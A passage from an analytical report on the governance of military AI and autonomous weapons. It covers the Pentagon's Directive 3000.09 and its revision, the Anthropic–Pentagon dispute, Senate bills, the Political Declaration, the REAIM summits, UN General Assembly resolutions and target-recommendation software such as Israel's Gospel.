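On Tan's reading, the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon. Tan adds that no reports suggest otherwise, but that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying one. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS went further, claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

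The directive's text doesn't support the official's claim. It prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines autonomous weapons as those that can attack without further intervention, and it explains how to get them approved. Tan's reading is more defensible, because the exemptions for lethal autonomous weapons are all defensive, so an offensive one would need senior approval or a waiver. The text can't show whether anyone in the Pentagon has granted either, so the safest conclusion is that no such approval is publicly known.

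Changing a software setting may also be enough to make some weapons count as autonomous. Tan describes the defence company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly find and track targets and coordinate attacks by themselves. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to strike, so in practice the Altius is semi-autonomous.

That classification depends on intention, because the directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended to" engage. The chair in Geneva said the Group's description of an autonomous weapon depends instead on what the system can do. A drone that can choose its own targets, but that the army uses only with an operator's approval, could therefore be semi-autonomous under the directive and still fit the Group's description. An American delegate could accept the Group's wording without agreeing that the Pentagon should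 reclassify any weapons.

### The overdue revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that.

The memorandum could lead to either a looser or a tougher directive. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and officials under time pressure could easily count the senior review as one. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to weapons, the new directive would be tougher than the old one, since nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has lost its radio link.

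Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about the speed. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases if hastily fielded weapons caused accidents. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried, telling NOTUS that the directive was written to adapt to new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons anyway. His point about reliability is fair for weapons that don't work, but it is less reassuring for weapons that usually work well and occasionally attack the wrong target.

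Some proposals would widen the directive. Tan wants the Pentagon to clarify how the directive applies to AI agents that plan operations, and *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software connecting sensors to weapons should itself count as a weapon system. The House version of the annual defence bill would order an update covering software that recommends targets, which the current directive mostly leaves out.

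No new version of the directive had been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but for now outsiders can assess only the 2023 text. Hegseth has moved faster on organisational changes. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots, with a target date of October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command will presumably need to know which of its weapons require senior review, so a long delay in updating the directive would be awkward for the Pentagon as well as its critics.

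### Anthropic and Congress

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about whether a policy like this is enough. Tess Bridgeman, Harold Koh with several co-authors, and Chris Rogers all wrote about the dispute for Just Security in March 2026. The Pentagon reportedly wanted to use the company's AI model, Claude, for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the best current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon was not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon. But the Pentagon can rewrite or waive the directive, which is only a policy, whereas a contract would have given Anthropic some say. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California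 found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

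Congress could settle part of this by putting the human-judgment standard into law. Wilbanks and Chappell compared six Senate bills in July 2026 and found that nearly all required some form of human control, although none fully defined it. The Senate's version of the defence bill borrows from several of them. It would prohibit lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment, and it drops the waiver in Slotkin's bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would also require ways to intervene or stop an attack, and a fail-safe for taking manual control. A swarm that had lost its radio link would have trouble meeting those requirements. Wilbanks and Chappell mainly criticise the bills for concentrating on the final decision to fire and neglecting the work that leads up to it. The US military reportedly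 selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran, and the bills don't specify how much time or information a person needs to check a target properly. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggested what members should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. The House and Senate usually vote on a compromise defence bill in December or January. If the Senate's wording survives, the Pentagon will no longer be able to abandon the standard by reissuing its directive.

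## The Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the General Assembly resolutions

While the Geneva talks continued, governments tried to set standards for military AI without a treaty. The United States wrote a Political Declaration and asked other governments to endorse it. The Netherlands and South Korea began the REAIM summits, where companies, academics and campaigners join the discussion and governments can sign a closing document. In the UN General Assembly, all 193 member states can vote on resolutions, which pass by majority.

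None of these texts is legally binding or needs every government's consent. A government that dislikes one can refuse to sign it or vote against it, and carry on as before. The Declaration and the summits go beyond autonomous weapons to cover all military AI, including software for intelligence and logistics, while the General Assembly has separate resolutions on autonomous weapons and on military AI.

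### What the Declaration commits states to

American officials presented a draft at the first REAIM summit in February 2023 and finished the text that November. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has ten measures. Under the main ones, states should:

- carry out legal reviews or take similar steps to keep their use of military AI within international law;
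- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons;
- take steps to minimise unintended bias;
- use data, methods and documentation that their own defence staff can audit;
- train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits and to resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily;
- give each system a well-defined use and test it for that use throughout its life;
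- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Endorsing governments also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out these measures. They set no deadline or format, and the audits are internal, so outsiders have little means of checking.

The draft was stricter than the final text in two respects. In Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin counted 12 guidelines in the draft, including one requiring appropriate levels of human judgment, the standard in Directive 3000.09. The final text has only "appropriate care" and "context-informed judgments". It also omits the draft's call for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both changes presumably made the declaration easier to sign.

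Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* that 47 states had endorsed the Declaration by November 2023. By September 2024, 54 had, according to Vestner and Simon Cleobury in Just Security's *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*. China, Russia and Israel were not among them. The endorsing states held their first plenary in March 2024 and later set up working groups.

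The present US administration has dropped the project in practice. In February 2026 Vestner and Cleobury wrote in Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* that the process had stopped with the change of administration in 2025, and in a July article they called it suspended. Neither article reports a formal withdrawal, so the American endorsement may still formally stand. But the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and accepts "any lawful use" as the limit. The Declaration also calls for lawful use, but adds measures on bias, audits and training.

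### Three summits and fewer signatures

About 2,000 people attended the Hague summit of February 2023, and 80 states joined its closed roundtable. The summit produced a Call to Action, which encouraged governments to keep talking and share good practice. Vestner and François-Blouin counted 57 supporters, including the United States and China, and found the text rather unspecific. Brazil, India, South Africa and Austria did not endorse it. The first three were wary of making norms outside the UN. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

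Before the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a group of 35 countries, including China, negotiated a Blueprint for Action. Vestner and Cleobury reported before the meeting that the group had agreed on the text, but China then declined to endorse it. They later wrote that the main reason was a passage on keeping people involved in decisions about nuclear weapons. Brianna Rosen, writing in Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024), counted 61 endorsements and about 30 governments that attended without endorsing. Rosen suggested that democracies were taking a more values-driven approach than authoritarian states, which may help explain China's position but not why Israel didn't endorse the Blueprint, or why Brazil, India and South Africa had declined the milder text a year earlier.

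The Blueprint listed 20 actions but gave little guidance on how to carry them out. The organisers of the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, tried to provide that guidance in Pathways to Action. The document covered human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* (Pandey, 2026) reported that 35 of the 85 states present signed on the day. Three weeks later, RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) put the total at 40. The United States and China declined to sign, and Israel did not endorse the document either.

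In Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026), Zena Assaad links these absences to the more detailed commitments. This is plausible, but no government had given an official reason, and there are other explanations. The United States had already turned against international rules on military AI in general. China's objection in 2024 concerned nuclear weapons, and RSIS notes that the new document left out a recommendation for a binding agreement on human control of nuclear decisions. RSIS also points to worsening relations between Washington and Europe and to the momentum lost when the summit was delayed from 2025.

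Assaad mainly criticizes the hype around AI. Speakers in A Coruña talked of "AI solutions" without specifying the problem, and an opening panel recommended faster procurement so that armies could keep up with the technology. Assaad replies that AI doesn't develop by itself. Engineers build each system through a long series of decisions, and procurement is slow partly because armies use it to check whether the system works and is safe. Assaad attributes the fear of falling behind largely to marketing.

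Assaad also describes AI as a technology that has yet to deliver on its promises, a claim that is much less convincing now, given how much AI has improved since March. The point about procurement doesn't depend on that claim, because a very capable system can still fail in a setting where nobody has tested it, and an army needs to test more often when the technology changes faster. Assaad does credit the Pathways document with practical recommendations on testing and verification.

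RSIS doubted in February that there would be a fourth summit. Kenya has since offered to host one in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The votes in New York

The General Assembly's First Committee votes on resolutions on these subjects in October or November, and the full Assembly then votes on them, usually in December. Austria has led the resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded REAIM, introduced a separate series on military AI in 2024, and Mexico added a resolution on nuclear command systems in 2025.

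| Resolution | Subject | Main request | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | Autonomous weapons | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others | For |
| 79/62 (2024) | Autonomous weapons | Two days of consultations in New York | For |
| 79/239 (2024) | Military AI | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others | For |
| 80/57 (2025) | Autonomous weapons | Completion of the Geneva Group's work on elements | Against |
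| 80/58 (2025) | Military AI | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva | Against |
| 80/23 (2025) | AI in nuclear command and control | Urgent attention in disarmament bodies | Not in favour |

The full Assembly adopted the three resolutions on autonomous weapons by large majorities of 152 votes to 4 (11 abstentions), 166 to 3 (15 abstentions) and 164 to 6 (7 abstentions). It adopted the first resolution on military AI by a similar margin, 159 to 2 (5 abstentions). Russia voted against all four. The nuclear resolution was more divisive, and every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained.

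The United States changed its vote in 2025 and opposed the resolution on military AI. The Trump administration said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology and over American forces. It also called deciding the future of AI at the UN a gross violation of national sovereignty. The resolution only arranged a three-day discussion, so the objection was to where such discussions might lead. That concern had some basis, because the Secretary-General had just recommended a dedicated UN process and many states wanted one.

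The title of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates that support for the latest resolution remained about as high in autumn 2026. The total does not show how the United States voted, but Washington had shown little sign of softening. It did not attend the informal exchanges on military AI that June.

Vestner and Cleobury describe those exchanges in Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, published on 30 July 2026. Most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. China supported a new process. Russia had voted against the resolution but attended, and called REAIM "destructive". Russia proposed holding the talks in the UN Disarmament Commission, which works by consensus. American objections had prevented the commission from meeting formally that year, and Vestner and Cleobury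 suspect that Russia made the proposal partly to cause trouble.

They recommend a working group on specific topics, and suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join. It might, but it would also repeat the main weakness of the Geneva talks. They also think the present American administration would almost certainly stay out of any such UN process. A majority rule would at least let the other states finish a text. The case for consensus would be stronger if a future administration wanted to return.

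The sponsors also had a timing problem, because the First Committee met in October, before the Geneva Review Conference decided in November what to do about autonomous weapons. In February, Vestner and Cleobury had predicted loud calls for a treaty through the Assembly if the conference produced less than a full mandate to negotiate. They thought states would then be unlikely to agree to a second formal process on military AI. The November mandate, to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, falls short of a full mandate to negotiate, so if they are right, a broad working group may have to wait.

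### Software that falls outside weapons rules

Rosen's *Unhuman Killings*, published by Just Security in December 2023, is about Israel's air campaign in Gaza and Gospel, a system that analyses intelligence and recommends targets. The article shows that rules on autonomous weapons might miss such systems. Israel's former chief of staff said that the army used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 conflict an AI system generated 100 a day, half of which the army attacked. In the war that began in October 2023, the army reported more than 12,000 targets in the first 27 days, or over 400 a day.

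People still approved the strikes, but Rosen doubts that they could check so many targets properly. Tal Mimran, who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, said that such acceleration limits how much judgment reviewers can exercise. Engineers also had no examples for training the software to reject a target, because the army had kept no records of targets that analysts had examined and rejected.

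The evidence on how fast Gospel produced targets is much stronger than the evidence on how that speed affected civilians. The target figures come from Israeli officials, who had no obvious reason to make the software look careless. But Rosen lists other likely causes of the high death toll, including looser targeting rules, unguided bombs and Hamas fighters hiding among civilians, and nobody outside the army knows Gospel's error rate. The evidence supports little more than her conclusion that AI may partly explain the deaths.

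Rosen predicted that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover Gospel, which is neither fully autonomous nor a weapon. The description that the Geneva Group accepted in September 2026 supports her prediction, since Gospel only recommends targets. Diplomats reportedly deleted a provision on human review in that session. It might have narrowed the gap a little, but only for weapons the text already covered.

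Both voluntary texts cover decision-support software. The Declaration's definition of AI includes "generating recommendations", and the Blueprint mentions decision-support systems by name. But Israel, whose practice prompted much of the concern, has endorsed neither. The Declaration also sets no minimum time for checking a target and no limit on how many targets one officer may approve in a day. It calls for training on automation bias, but that training helps only if officers have time to question the system's recommendations.

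### Whether voluntary rules change anything

Rosen and Tess Bridgeman took up this problem at the Seoul summit, in panels they introduced in Just Security's *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI*. Rosen was blunter on the journal's podcast, *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit* (2024), where she called the Blueprint's principles "quite banal" and complained that the debate had focused on weapons at the expense of decision-support systems. She argued that governments should publish their policies and redacted legal reviews, collect case studies, and agree on how the law applies to particular uses. Bridgeman argued for openness partly on practical grounds, because it builds trust in AI systems and armies more quickly adopt systems they trust.

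These proposals are more useful than another list of principles, because outsiders could check whether a government had carried them out. But they depend on governments volunteering information about secret programmes. Rosen also wanted the United States to press Israel to sign the Declaration, but the administration that might have done so left office four months later.

Defenders of voluntary rules usually argue that such rules can include states that would reject a treaty, and there is good evidence for this. In September 2024 Vestner and Cleobury named six major military states that opposed any new binding instrument, and four of them, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, endorsed the Blueprint within days. China signed the Call to Action. Neither document required the years of argument over wording that took place in Geneva. But the American position shows how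 little such an endorsement binds a government, and the most specific summit document got the fewest signatures.

It is much harder to show that the texts changed what any army does. None of the Just Security articles on the summits identifies a weapon or targeting procedure that a government altered because of the texts. Part of the difficulty is that many of the Declaration's supporters had already accepted much of its content, since the Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and NATO did so in 2021. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) warned that the Blueprint would achieve little unless governments paid to implement it.

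The visible results are mostly preparatory. REAIM's organisers held workshops in Singapore, Santiago, Istanbul and Nairobi, which may have helped governments with no policy on military AI to begin one. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), covers a later round of regional consultations, including an exercise on which assurances to require when buying AI systems. Such exercises could affect procurement, but the report records what participants thought important, and armies may use other criteria when they buy.

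In the Carnegie Council article, Rosen finds a more hopeful precedent in drone warfare. She argues that experience there suggests policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may work better in practice than formal regulation. Such rules can govern operations directly, since commanders have to follow them, but are also easy to reverse. President Obama tightened the rules for drone strikes outside war zones in 2013, and President Trump replaced them with looser ones in 2017.
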